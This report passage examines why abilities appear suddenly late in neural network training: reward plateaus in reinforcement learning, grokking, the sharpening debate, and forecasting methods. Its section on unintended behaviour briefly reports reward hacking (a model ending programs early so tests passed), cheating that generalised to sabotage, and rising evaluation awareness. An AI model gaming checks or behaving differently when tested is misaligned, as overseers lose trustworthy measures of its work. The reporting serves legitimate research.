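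Yang and colleagues used part of this design. They branched from successive checkpoints and then removed the noise, so every checkpoint had already gone through noisy training. They also measured flatness and test loss instead of an ability that emerges late in training. Networks are easier to test in this way than bacteria, because a checkpoint that includes the optimiser's internal state preserves everything that training has changed, whereas a single bacterial strain may be a poor guide to what its whole population would have done.

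## Does long reinforcement learning on the same tasks produce sudden abilities?

Long reinforcement learning on the same tasks can give a language model a sudden ability, but the best-documented jump followed earlier training with a different reward. The model went from under 1% to nearly 100% on a family of puzzles after about 450 training steps without visible improvement. Researchers had first rewarded it for partly correct solutions, and without this preparation it learned nothing. Other experiments suggest that including easier tasks in the training mix can also prepare a model for a jump. Researchers still dispute whether these abilities are new or whether the model could already use them, but with very low probability.

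### Why all-or-nothing rewards create plateaus

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The program may compare the model's final answer with the correct one or run its code on test cases. The reward is often 1 for complete success and 0 for anything else.

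A widely used training method, GRPO, compares attempts at the same problem with one another. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up RL*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If one of 16 attempts succeeds, its advantage is nearly 4 and each failed attempt's is about −0.26. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the average, so there is no difference to learn from.

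| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Expected successes in a training step with 48 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 7.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.77 |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |

If a model succeeds on 0.01% of its attempts, and each training step consists of 16 attempts at each of 48 problems, only about one step in 13 will include a success. The model learns nothing about how to solve the problems from the other steps.

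Once successes occur, they speed up learning. Suppose that a single adjustable number determines the success probability p, and that training follows the average gradient of the reward. Then p grows at the rate p² × (1 − p)², because the frequency of successes is proportional to p and, at first, so is the amount each success raises p. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 905 units of time, from 1% to 10% about 95, and from 10% to 90% only 27. Each tenfold rise during the plateau takes about a tenth as long as the one before, whereas in the equation for smooth growth used earlier in this report, each took about the same time. The final rise therefore looks even more sudden here.

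A model that occasionally succeeds at a task will not necessarily improve with training. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights produced a target sequence about 0.5% of the time before training. Rewarding only complete matches failed to teach it the sequence. When partial matches also earned reward, its match rate rose to nearly 50%.

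### From no successes to nearly 100%

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, wanted a task that a language model could not have seen before. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for these factories and generated new puzzles. In the family of puzzles they studied most closely, a program has to accept every robot whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

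They used 742 of these puzzles for training and 100 for testing. Their model, a version of Qwen3-4B with about 4 billion weights, solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. After those 12,800 failures, its true average success rate could still have been as high as about 1 in 4,300, which would give one success every five or six training steps. Plain training with the all-or-nothing reward nevertheless stalled.

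Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that its program passed. This score rose but levelled off after about 100 steps, while complete solutions remained extremely rare. They then returned to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model still fully solved less than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply, and the finished model solved nearly all the test puzzles. A run of 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 graphics processors, so the plateau lasted more than a day.

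The researchers call this grokking, but it is closer to abrupt learning, because the model was failing on its training problems too.

Sun and colleagues describe the plateau as exploration. The model may have made hidden progress during this period, but they did not measure it. Another of their experiments suggests that rare successes were already driving such progress. When they stored successful attempts and reused up to three of them whenever the same puzzle came up again, the jump came sooner. This could not have worked without some successes during the plateau. Adding feedback about failed test cases made the jump come even sooner, but made training less stable.

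### Was the preparation neutral?

The researchers changed the reward after the warm-up, so the training conditions were not fixed throughout this experiment. The plateau and the jump both occurred under one unchanged reward, but they began from a model that the warm-up had already prepared. The warm-up directly rewarded programs that passed more test cases, but the share of complete solutions hardly changed during it.

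A second experiment by Sun and colleagues is better evidence of a jump under fixed conditions. The same model had to write programs that simulate bouncing balls, with 1,000 training problems in each of six families. The model could already solve some of these problems, so the researchers used the all-or-nothing reward from the start. Success on the training problems stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around step 200. The plateau was shorter than in the puzzle experiment, and the first successes probably came from the easier problems.

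Training also helped the model solve some new problems. After training only on separate skills, it solved 60% to 70% of the problems that combined two of them, up from almost none. It still failed on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as special starting conditions that make a ball repeat its path exactly.

Sun and colleagues saw similar jumps with a larger model, Nemotron-14B, on the original puzzles, and with Qwen3-4B on puzzles about more complicated patterns. Performance on the more complicated puzzles collapsed with further training. They list only one seed in their settings, so these results do not show how much the timing of a jump varies by chance.

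The warm-up failed on a harder puzzle family, where partial credit rose a little and then stopped, and the model never found a complete solution. Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up, but only if they were of the right kind. The model first trained on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. Pattern-matching puzzles prepared it for the target family, but puzzles that treat the tape as a binary number did not. The digital organisms that evolved EQU also needed rewards for simpler functions, though no particular function was essential.

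### The gap between difficulty levels

In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how easier problems can prepare a model for harder ones. In their task, a small transformer receives a starting state and a list of instructions, and must apply them in order. It can already carry out a single instruction almost perfectly, but must learn which one to attend to at each step. It earns a reward only if the final state is right.

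Let Δ measure how much more likely the model is to choose the correct next state than an unrelated one. For a problem with L steps, Huang and colleagues show that, once attention is sufficiently focused,

success rate ≈ Δ^L, and strength of the learning signal ∝ Δ^L × (1 − Δ).

With Δ = 0.5, the success rate is about 3% for 5 steps and about 3 in 100 billion for 35 steps. With Δ = 0.9, the rates are 59% for 5 steps and 2.5% for 35, and with Δ = 0.99 they are 95% and 70%. Success rates on long problems are lower than these figures, because a model with the same weights has a smaller Δ when it must divide its attention among more instructions.

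Short problems therefore provide a learning signal first. As the model gets better at them, its attention becomes more focused, which also helps with longer problems. But the signal from the short problems fades as Δ approaches 1. Further progress depends on the ratio R between the lengths of neighbouring difficulty levels. If R is small, the longer problems start to provide a signal before the shorter ones stop, and the model progresses steadily. If R is large, the signal from the shorter problems has almost disappeared before the longer ones become learnable.

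Theorem 5.1 describes the second case. After the model reaches 99% success at one problem length, it takes a long time to reach even 1% at the next, then goes from 1% to 99% comparatively quickly. During the wait, training on the short problems still slowly improves the model's attention, so the model is making hidden progress under a weak gradient, not drifting randomly.

With large gaps, the wait grows with the number of possible states, d, raised to the power C − 1, where C depends on how sharply the network distinguishes the right next state. Theorem 5.2 gives an upper limit on the wait for moderate ratios, with the smaller exponent C × R / (C + R) − 1. If C and R are both 4, the exponents are 3 and 1. Ignoring factors that both formulas share, doubling the number of states then makes the wait eight times as long with large gaps, but at most about twice as long with moderate ones.

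The theorems assume a simplified transformer that can already perform single steps almost perfectly, and they apply as the number of states becomes very large. In a small simulation by Huang and colleagues, a network trained on problems of 5, 15 and 45 steps together improved steadily. A network trained on 5 and 35 steps learned the short problems but remained near zero on the long ones until the run ended. That run showed the predicted plateau but not the jump that should follow it.

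Two Qwen models were also trained to multiply numbers, with a reward only for an exactly correct product. Each run lasted 1,000 steps. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion weights, quickly exceeded 90% when it trained only on three-digit or only on four-digit numbers. It stayed at zero throughout when it trained only on five-digit numbers.

| Model | Digit lengths in a mix with small gaps | Digit lengths in a mix with large gaps |
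|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4, 6, 10 | 4, 10, 18 |

With small gaps, the models learned the lengths one after another, and even the hardest began to improve. With large gaps, they plateaued for a long time before improving on the next length, and never solved the hardest. The smaller model's failure on five-digit numbers alone therefore probably came from the training mix, not from a fixed limit of the network.

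The experiments do not yet provide a usable rule for when a gap is too large. A ratio of 3 gave steady progress in the simulation, but in multiplication, going from 3 to 6 digits counted as a large gap even though the ratio is only 2, possibly because doubling the number of digits quadruples the number of single-digit products in long multiplication. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may need different knowledge, not just more steps.

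### New abilities or more reliable ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that this kind of training mostly makes a model more reliable at problems it could already solve. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts.

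Suppose, for example, that a base model solves each of 100 problems in 2% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is over 99%. If training raises the success rate to 90% on 60 problems and lowers it to zero on the other 40, pass@1 rises to 54% while pass@256 falls to 60%. Researchers call this sharpening, because the model concentrates its probability on fewer kinds of answer.

In one of Yue and colleagues' runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 gradually fell. To check that the base models weren't guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On one set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The study does not establish whether much longer training would produce a different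 result.

Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA made the opposing case in *ProRL* (2025). According to Sun and colleagues' summary, prolonged training expanded what a model could do on tasks where the base model was weak, particularly puzzles with letters arranged in two dimensions. In *Scaling Up RL*, a separate report from the same group, the researchers ran prolonged training in eight successive stages. The environment was not fixed, because during these stages they added data, changed the reward, and repeatedly reset part of the training procedure when progress stopped or performance fell.

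*Scaling Up RL* reports an improvement of 54.8% on logic puzzles, but part of the gain came from better formatting. The base model often put its answers in the wrong kind of brackets, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. The report gives pass@1 results without comparing the models at large k, so its results cannot settle the dispute with Yue and colleagues.

Several newer results support sharpening, though some rest on small differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. These figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so if the test had 30 problems, the drop amounts to one problem. In *Flat-RLVR* (2026), a model trained with GRPO lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4%. Chance may explain part of both figures. A model that solves a problem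 in 0.2% of attempts has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, so the same model could easily fail in one test and succeed in the next.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests how much a base model needs to change. The researchers had the base model answer competition problems, but substituted the trained model's first-choice token wherever the two models' first choices differed. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way recovered 90.5% of the improvement in pass@1. The mixed answers also had a higher pass@256 than the trained model's. The base model therefore already had most of what a correct solution needed, though the substitutions helped it in exactly the right places.

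Other experiments found broader gains, depending on where training started and what was rewarded. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from a model's original training, and both pass@1 and pass@32 improved. If the model had first been trained on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning only sharpened it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarding each correct step led a model to combine partial solutions into valid ones that differed from its training examples.

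### Many steps in a row

Reinforcement learning may expand a model's abilities more on tasks that require a long series of actions. *KARL* (2026) trained a model to search for information, and the trained model's best result in two attempts exceeded the base model's best in 16. But Yue and colleagues found that base models sometimes needed hundreds of attempts to match trained ones, so 16 attempts are too few to rule out sharpening.

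*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) also found that trained models stayed ahead of base models as the number of attempts grew, on tasks such as writing code and using tools. The researchers then compared the two models' next actions from identical situations. The trained model chose better in only 46.8% of situations in a coding task and 42.8% in a navigation game. Its advantage appeared mainly after mistakes. When the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained model still completed the navigation game 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the base model. Its overall advantage shrank or disappeared when the models had only a few turns.

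A model can learn to complete a whole task without making better individual decisions on average. The base model often gave each of the trained model's actions a reasonable probability, but was very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. For example, if recovering from mistakes raises a model's chance of getting through each of 20 steps from 80% to 98%, the model completes the task in 67% of attempts instead of about 1%.

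The sharpening dispute is partly about how improbable an ability must be before it counts as new. Yue and colleagues point out that generating random text would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. The model that learned the Manufactoria puzzles is the clearest exception to their pattern, since it went from no successes in 128 attempts to nearly complete success, but its initial success rate may have been one in 10,000 or one in a million rather than zero. Sharpening can also be sudden. In the growth equation above, a success rate that starts at 0.1% stays low for a long time and then rises quickly, even though the model could sometimes solve the problem from the beginning.

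Evidence from inside a model suggests a more gradual change. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features linked to reasoning whose scores rose steadily from near zero during training. The researchers interpret these features as newly built. They selected features that started near zero and ended clearly positive, so the selection guaranteed that the scores would rise, though not that they would rise steadily. Even if features grow gradually, the success rate that depends on them can jump.

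### Earlier training that changes later learning

Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, tested more directly whether earlier training prepares a model to learn something new. He trained pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model. In each pair, one copy's rewards depended on its answers, while the other received the same rewards regardless of its answers, a design borrowed from experiments on learned helplessness in animals. Both copies then learned a new task, and the copy whose rewards had depended on its answers learned faster in every pair. Schulz found the same advantage with a larger model.

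This difference resembles potentiation because an ordinary evaluation before the new task may not reveal it. But it is not evidence for neutral drift, because rewards unrelated to the answers changed the second copy's weights without teaching it anything useful, and that copy later learned more slowly. The comparison alone does not show whether meaningful rewards helped the first copy or meaningless ones harmed the second. Schulz also measured the speed of learning, not the chance of a sudden jump.

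### Behaviour that nobody intended

Training under fixed rules can also produce behaviour that the designers did not want. In a well-known early example from OpenAI, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding or for finding the other team. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb over the walls, and the hiders soon responded by locking the ramps away.

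After about 380 million games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box, take hold of it and move it across the floor while standing on top, which let them look into the shelters. The designers had not expected this. No new strategy of comparable importance had appeared for more than 200 million games. The researchers tracked how the agents moved objects throughout training, so the evidence for this sequence comes from more than two measurements. Each change was quick compared with the whole run, but still took millions of games. The rules stayed the same, but each team's opponents kept improving, and every new strategy changed what the other team could gain.

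Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) describe a model that, while learning to write code, found it could end a program before all the tests had run and still receive credit. The exploit arose during training, but this example alone does not establish how abruptly it spread.

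*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where such cheating worked. When the model learned to cheat, its scores for other harmful behaviour, such as sabotage, also rose sharply. The researchers tested the model repeatedly during training, so this is evidence of an abrupt change. Because they had supplied the relevant knowledge, the experiment does not show how long a model would take to discover the same exploits unaided.

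Other side effects have appeared both suddenly and gradually. In the third stage of training in *Scaling Up RL*, answers suddenly became much longer, mainly because the model repeated itself and failed to stop. The researchers had added new training data at the start of that stage, and they later penalised answers that did not end properly. Earlier, when they continued the first stage with unchanged settings, performance on a programming test had dropped sharply. In Zhu and colleagues' coding task, by contrast, the average quality of individual steps fell slowly, by 0.097, while the reward for completing the whole task rose by 0.331.

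Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, has also increased during training. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported a rise from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental run. These two figures are not enough to tell whether the rise was gradual or abrupt.

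## Can a late jump be foreseen?

Researchers have foreseen late jumps in small networks when steady internal progress led up to the jump and they already knew what to measure. When a jump depends on a rare event, they can at best estimate how likely it is within a given time. The learning curve is flat before the jump in both cases, so researchers need repeated runs to tell them apart.

### Two ways to wait

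Suppose that network A needs about 50,000 steps of hidden progress before its score jumps, while network B has a 1 in 50,000 chance of finding the solution at each step. Both jump after 50,000 steps on average. All copies of A jump at around step 50,000. About 10% of the copies of B jump within 5,000 steps, and 14% still haven't jumped after 100,000.

A measure of hidden progress could give warning of the jump in network A, but network B makes no measurable progress before its jump, however long the wait. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) draws the lesson from grokking that a surprising jump should lead researchers to look for a better measure of the steady improvement underneath, which is good advice only if such improvement exists.

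Even steady progress can take several forms. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model of grokking simple enough to analyse exactly. Depending on the starting weights, weight decay and amount of data, different mechanisms can produce similar learning curves, and under some settings the model never reaches the target accuracy.

### Comparing the spread with the mean

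To find out whether a jump is equally likely at every step or results from steady progress, researchers can start many runs from one saved state and let the later random choices differ. They then divide the standard deviation of the times until the jump by their mean. This ratio is about 1 in the first case and much smaller in the second.

The ratio is small for grokking on arithmetic. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, Kataria (2026) trained networks under ten settings with five seeds each. The median ratio was 8%, and the highest was 18%, for a setting in which networks sometimes failed to grok.

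In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language and recorded when each learned to use repetition in its input, the ability that induction heads provide. All 30 jumped between steps 5,650 and 7,400, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 7% of the mean. The slowest run took 1.3 times as long as the fastest, whereas it would typically take about 120 times as long if the chance of a jump were constant throughout training.

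A small ratio does not rule out chance. If a network needs 10,000 steps of steady progress and then waits another 2,000 on average for a lucky event, the ratio is only 17%. Restarting copies from step 10,000 would show that this wait is random. A jump that needs four equally rare events in a row gives a ratio of 50%, which falls between the two cases.

Two mistakes can distort the test. If most runs end without a jump and researchers leave them out, a constant rate gives a ratio of about 58% instead of 100%. Mixing runs with different settings raises the ratio, which makes steady progress look random. Across all of Kataria's settings, the delay between learning the training examples and grokking ranged from 100 to over 100,000 steps.

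Different starting weights can also spread out the jump times. Each Pythia seed began with its own weights, so the scattered times at which the models gained abilities are only weak evidence of rare events.

### A network that waits for luck

Networks can also stay stuck at a worse solution until noise moves them out of it. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) trained a linear network with 170 weights on data with two relationships to learn. They first penalised large weights so heavily that the network kept only the stronger relationship. After they relaxed the penalty, learning both would have lowered the loss, but every path to that solution first raised it. The network stayed stuck for about 5,500 passes through the data, then suddenly learned the second relationship too. A network with fresh random weights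 learned both in about ten passes.

The logarithm of the average wait grew in proportion to the batch size divided by the learning rate, as expected from the physics of escape over a barrier. The results are averages over 50 seeds, so they do not show whether the spread of the waits matched their mean. But they suggest another way to distinguish the two cases. If noise-driven escape takes 100 times as long as it would without a barrier, halving the learning rate raises that factor to about 10,000.

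Ordinary grokking responds far less strongly to the learning rate. In Kataria's fit, halving the learning rate lengthens the time to grokking by a factor of 1.4. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same change roughly doubles the delay. Ersoy and Wiesner propose noise-driven escape as an explanation of grokking in general, but these results and the small spread between seeds count against it for arithmetic tasks.

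### Restarting later in the plateau

Restarts from several points along a plateau show whether anything is changing.

| What happens during the plateau | Remaining wait from a later starting point |
|---|---|
| Steady progress | Shorter by the time that has passed |
| A constant chance of a rare event | The same |
| A preparatory change that makes the event likelier | The same until the change, then shorter |

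The citrate replays fit the last row because late strains succeeded more often than early ones but still mostly failed. In such cases, preparation can be detected as a higher success rate, but the exact time of the jump remains unpredictable.

Measuring this rate takes many restarts. Escondo and Ferguson used over 176 million restarts to compare ways of sampling a simulated population of 1,000. Random samples slightly underestimated the population's chance of success on average, and samples of 10 organisms varied more than samples of 100. Networks are easier to copy, but a single restart can still give a misleading result. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that in a network with about 12,000 weights, tiny rounding differences determined the outcome for a sixth of the seeds but did not change the overall success rate.

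### How often does citrate use evolve?

Lenski's experiment offers a single event from which to estimate a rate. Suppose that every population had the same constant chance of gaining citrate use in each generation. Ara−3 waited 31,500 generations. Counting 60,000 for each of the other eleven gives

31,500 + 11 × 60,000 = 691,500 population-generations,

and one event in that time means a rate of about 1.4 per million. The 95% interval runs from 0.04 to 8 per million, a factor of about 220 between its ends.

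*The Longest-Running Evolution Experiment Has Been Going For 80,000 Generations* (Felton, 2025) reports that the populations passed 80,000 generations in 2024, when the Barrick Lab still listed Ara−3 as the only citrate user. This raises the total to 911,500 population-generations and lowers the estimate to 1.1 per million, with an interval of 0.03 to 6. If the daily transfers have continued without a long break, the populations are now at about 85,000 generations, and the estimate would be about 1.0 per million if no second case has appeared.

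At a rate of 1.1 per million generations in each population, the chance that at least one of the other eleven populations gains citrate use in the next 10,000 generations, or about four years, is 11%. Across the interval for the rate, that chance ranges from 0.3% to 49%.

The replays undermine even this modest forecast because they contradict its assumption of a constant rate. In the replay that kept the usual medium and daily transfers, 72 restarts of about 3,700 generations each produced four citrate users, or about 15 per million population-generations. At the main experiment's rate, the restarts would have produced at least four of the five events only about 1% of the time. All four also came from strains of generation 30,500 or later, so the rate in late strains must have been higher still.

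The figure of 1.1 per million is therefore an average over populations and periods with very different chances of evolving citrate use. It is probably far too high for a population in which the first step is harmful, and too low for one that needs only one more mutation.

### When nothing has happened yet

If a rare event has not occurred, its rate may be zero or merely low. At a constant rate r, the chance of seeing no event during a time n is e^(−r × n), which falls to 5% when r × n is about 3. This gives the rule of three, an upper limit on the rate with 95% confidence:

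r ≤ 3 / n.

The eleven populations without citrate users have gone through 880,000 generations in total, so the average rate at which they evolve citrate use is at most 3.4 per million generations. For any one of these populations alone, the upper limit is about 38 per million generations, which rules out only average waits shorter than about 27,000 generations.

If a network's score has been flat for 100,000 steps, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 jumps per 100,000 steps. At that rate, the chance of a jump in the next 100,000 steps would be 95%, so one flat run is compatible with almost any chance of a jump in that period. If 20 such runs are all flat, the limit falls to 0.15 per 100,000 steps, and the chance of a jump in any one run over the next 100,000 steps is at most 14%.

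That reassurance depends on assuming a constant rate. If the networks instead progress steadily towards a jump, all 20 could jump at step 110,000, and adding more seeds would not have revealed it.

### Forecasts made before the jump

Nanda and colleagues could calculate their progress measures only in hindsight, so Howe tested a measure chosen in advance. Induction heads depend on a head that attends to the previous token, so he used that head's appearance as the warning sign. He counted the ability as present once repetition in the input made the right token about seven times as probable.

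In the 30 transformers, the alarm came a median of 975 steps before the jump, or about 15% of the training time up to the jump. Networks with early alarms jumped early. After calibrating on 15 of the seeds, Howe predicted a window of about 300 steps for each of the other 15, and all 15 jumped within their windows. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, even with the best value chosen in hindsight.

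He then tested the rule on new runs without changing it further. It was right for all 10 seeds with a wider network and less repetition in the text, and for 9 of 10 in a different artificial language. It also gave no false alarms when he trained networks that could not gain the ability, either because their text contained no repetition or because they had only one layer.

Howe next tried to make his own rule fail. In a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, the rule gave a false alarm in all 10 networks that could not gain the ability. The head was a real preparatory change, but training had produced it for the other use, and the ability did not follow. Also requiring a slight improvement in copying at the same test removed these false alarms.

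The rule also depended on the speed of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and jump 2.27 times as long, so a window of fixed length would have failed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came about 84% of the way to the jump. Howe therefore predicted that the jump would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step, and it did in all five new runs at a different learning rate.

This version is much less precise. For a typical alarm at step 5,525, it predicts a jump between about 6,130 and 7,510, a window almost as wide as the range of all 30 original runs. Someone who had already trained several networks with the same settings would learn little from it. It is more useful when the settings are new, though it still gives no warning during the first five-sixths of the time before the jump.

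Howe tested one ability in very small networks, and nobody else seems to have repeated his forecasts. He points out that most abilities people worry about have no known precursor. When he tried to forecast grokking, one measure that needed no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it produced false alarms in a confirmation test. It had mostly been detecting his changes to the training procedure.

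### Signs of grokking in early training

*Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), an earlier attempt, looked for oscillations early in the training loss, which it linked to later grokking. According to Howe, this method predicts whether a network will grok but not when. The paper includes the caveat that a high learning rate can increase oscillations without directly leading to grokking.

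*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Xu trained on two random batches, repeated this from the same starting weights with the order reversed, and compared the results. On arithmetic tasks, the difference had risen sharply before grokking. Xu kept the same alarm threshold for two new tasks: turning commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and tracking how deeply brackets are nested.

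The alarm came before grokking in all 15 networks that grokked on the bracket task, and in 11 of 12 on the command task. A second measure, which had also given warning in arithmetic, changed only after grokking on the command task. Xu's formula for the warning time on that task is

warning time = 0.149 × (time to grokking)^1.18.

The slowest networks on that task took about 115,000 steps to grok. For these networks, the formula gives a warning time of about 140,000 steps, which would put the alarm before the start of training. With slow training, the measured alarms came in the first 3% to 10% of the wait, which is early enough to be useful but of little help in predicting when the jump will come.

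A warning signal is also of little use if it appears in networks that never jump. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) used a fall in spectral entropy, roughly a measure of how many independent directions a network uses. Entropy fell before grokking in transformers, but in a simpler type of network it fell well below the threshold and no grokking followed. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) reports a signal in an image network within 25 batches of a change to its training that looked harmful, but the change later improved the result it was expected to worsen. The paper acknowledges that the thresholds were chosen afterwards and that each condition had only one seed.

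### Forecasts from the training settings

Researchers can also predict grokking without an alarm, by working out how its timing depends on the settings. Truong and colleagues assume that a network groks when weight decay has reduced V, the sum of its squared weights, to a threshold. The delay after memorisation is then

delay ≈ log(V at memorisation / V at the threshold) / (2 × κ × learning rate × weight decay),

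where κ corrects for the training method and was about 0.24 in their one-layer transformers. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, a tenfold reduction in V takes about 4,800 steps.

The formula's constants were set using one combination of settings, and it then predicted the delays in 26 runs with other combinations. The average error was 17.7%, although the delays differed by up to 41 times. Delays vary by about 20% even between runs with identical settings, so a better formula could hardly have been much more accurate. However, the threshold comes from networks that have already grokked on the same kind of task, so the formula can predict when a known jump will happen under new settings but not whether an unknown one is coming. It also cannot apply to networks that grok without weight decay.

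Kataria's fit covers 297 networks that grokked. Doubling the share of the data used for training brought on grokking about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width brought it on only 1.2 times sooner. Nearly all networks grokked with a weight decay of at least 1, but fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria concludes that weak weight decay prevents grokking however long training lasts, but the runs cannot show that because they ended after 150,000 steps.

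The unit used to measure training also matters. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) finds that with smaller batches, induction heads form after more training steps but fewer tokens. A forecast in either unit will therefore fail if the batch size changes.

### Fine-tuning weaker models

For larger language models, the most practical approach is to give an earlier checkpoint some help and see whether the ability appears. Fine-tuning is a short period of further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, applied it to checkpoints of language models with 3, 7 and 13 billion weights. After fine-tuning, abilities appeared at a higher pretraining loss, which means in weaker models. More examples shifted the point further, following the formula

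loss at which the ability appears = k × (log D)^α + C,

where D is the number of examples and the other constants come from the fit. Extending the curve down to the few examples that fit into a prompt predicts when a model will gain the ability without fine-tuning. Prompting the weak models directly gave scores near chance, so it could show only that the ability had not appeared yet.

On four benchmarks, including school mathematics, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value. In some cases, the forecast worked with models trained on a quarter of the computation that the ability required. However, all four abilities had already appeared in larger models. The loss also falls slowly late in training, so an error of 0.1 there can correspond to a long time. The method also requires someone to have thought of the ability and collected examples of it.

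*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion weights gain skills in a similar order, even across model families. It also predicted learning curves for combined tasks, without testing the models on them, by comparing the models' internal representations of those tasks with their representations of other tasks. These results could help developers notice when a model is ahead of or behind the usual sequence. But the order does not determine when each skill appears, and Baherwani and colleagues found that the timing varies between random seeds.

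### How often to test, and when to stop

To catch a warning, researchers need checkpoints close enough together. If the warning comes 84% of the way to the jump, each checkpoint's step number must be at most 1.19 times the previous one's to guarantee a checkpoint between the warning and the jump. Covering steps 1,000 to 143,000 this way takes about 30 checkpoints. Pythia has 143 in that range, but none between steps 512 and 1,000, where Howe found that induction appeared in all five versions he tested. OLMo-2, a language model from another developer, had the precursor but not the ability at 1 billion training tokens. It had the ability by 21 billion, the next public checkpoint Howe used.

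Spacing checkpoints by a constant ratio works for forecasting but leaves large gaps late in a run. To date a late jump accurately, researchers can often run tests that need little compute, keep recent checkpoints for a while, and delete them if nothing has changed. They should define a jump as reaching a fixed score and staying at or above it for several tests. Howe first used half of each run's maximum, but a single late outlier made that threshold unreliable. Testing also has to continue after the jump, because the smallest Pythia model he examined later lost much of its induction ability.

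An ability's failure to appear is weaker evidence when fewer seeds were run. If a tenth of runs gain an ability, 29 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Spectral Entropy Collapse* notes that its own success in 10 of 10 runs is still compatible with a true rate of 69%. Developers of the largest models usually have only one run. They could branch that run, since ten copies of the last tenth of training take about as much compute as one full run, but the branches would not show what would have happened with other starting weights.

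Whether to stop a flat run depends on the expected wait. If researchers think it equally likely that the ability will never appear or that it has a constant chance of appearing at each step, with an average wait of 10,000 steps, then the chance that it is still to come falls from 50% to 27% after 10,000 flat steps and to 5% after 30,000. But if earlier runs show steady progress and a jump near step 50,000, then 30,000 flat steps are no reason to stop. If the timing of those jumps has a spread of 8%, a run that is still flat at step 62,000 is no longer behaving like the earlier runs.

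In reinforcement learning, success on easier problems is a better guide to whether a late jump is coming than the flat score on hard ones. Huang and colleagues' analysis implies that it is worth continuing a run while success on the easier problems is still rising. Once the model has nearly mastered those but still never solves the hard ones, adding problems of intermediate difficulty is likely to help more than training longer, though the environment is then no longer fixed.
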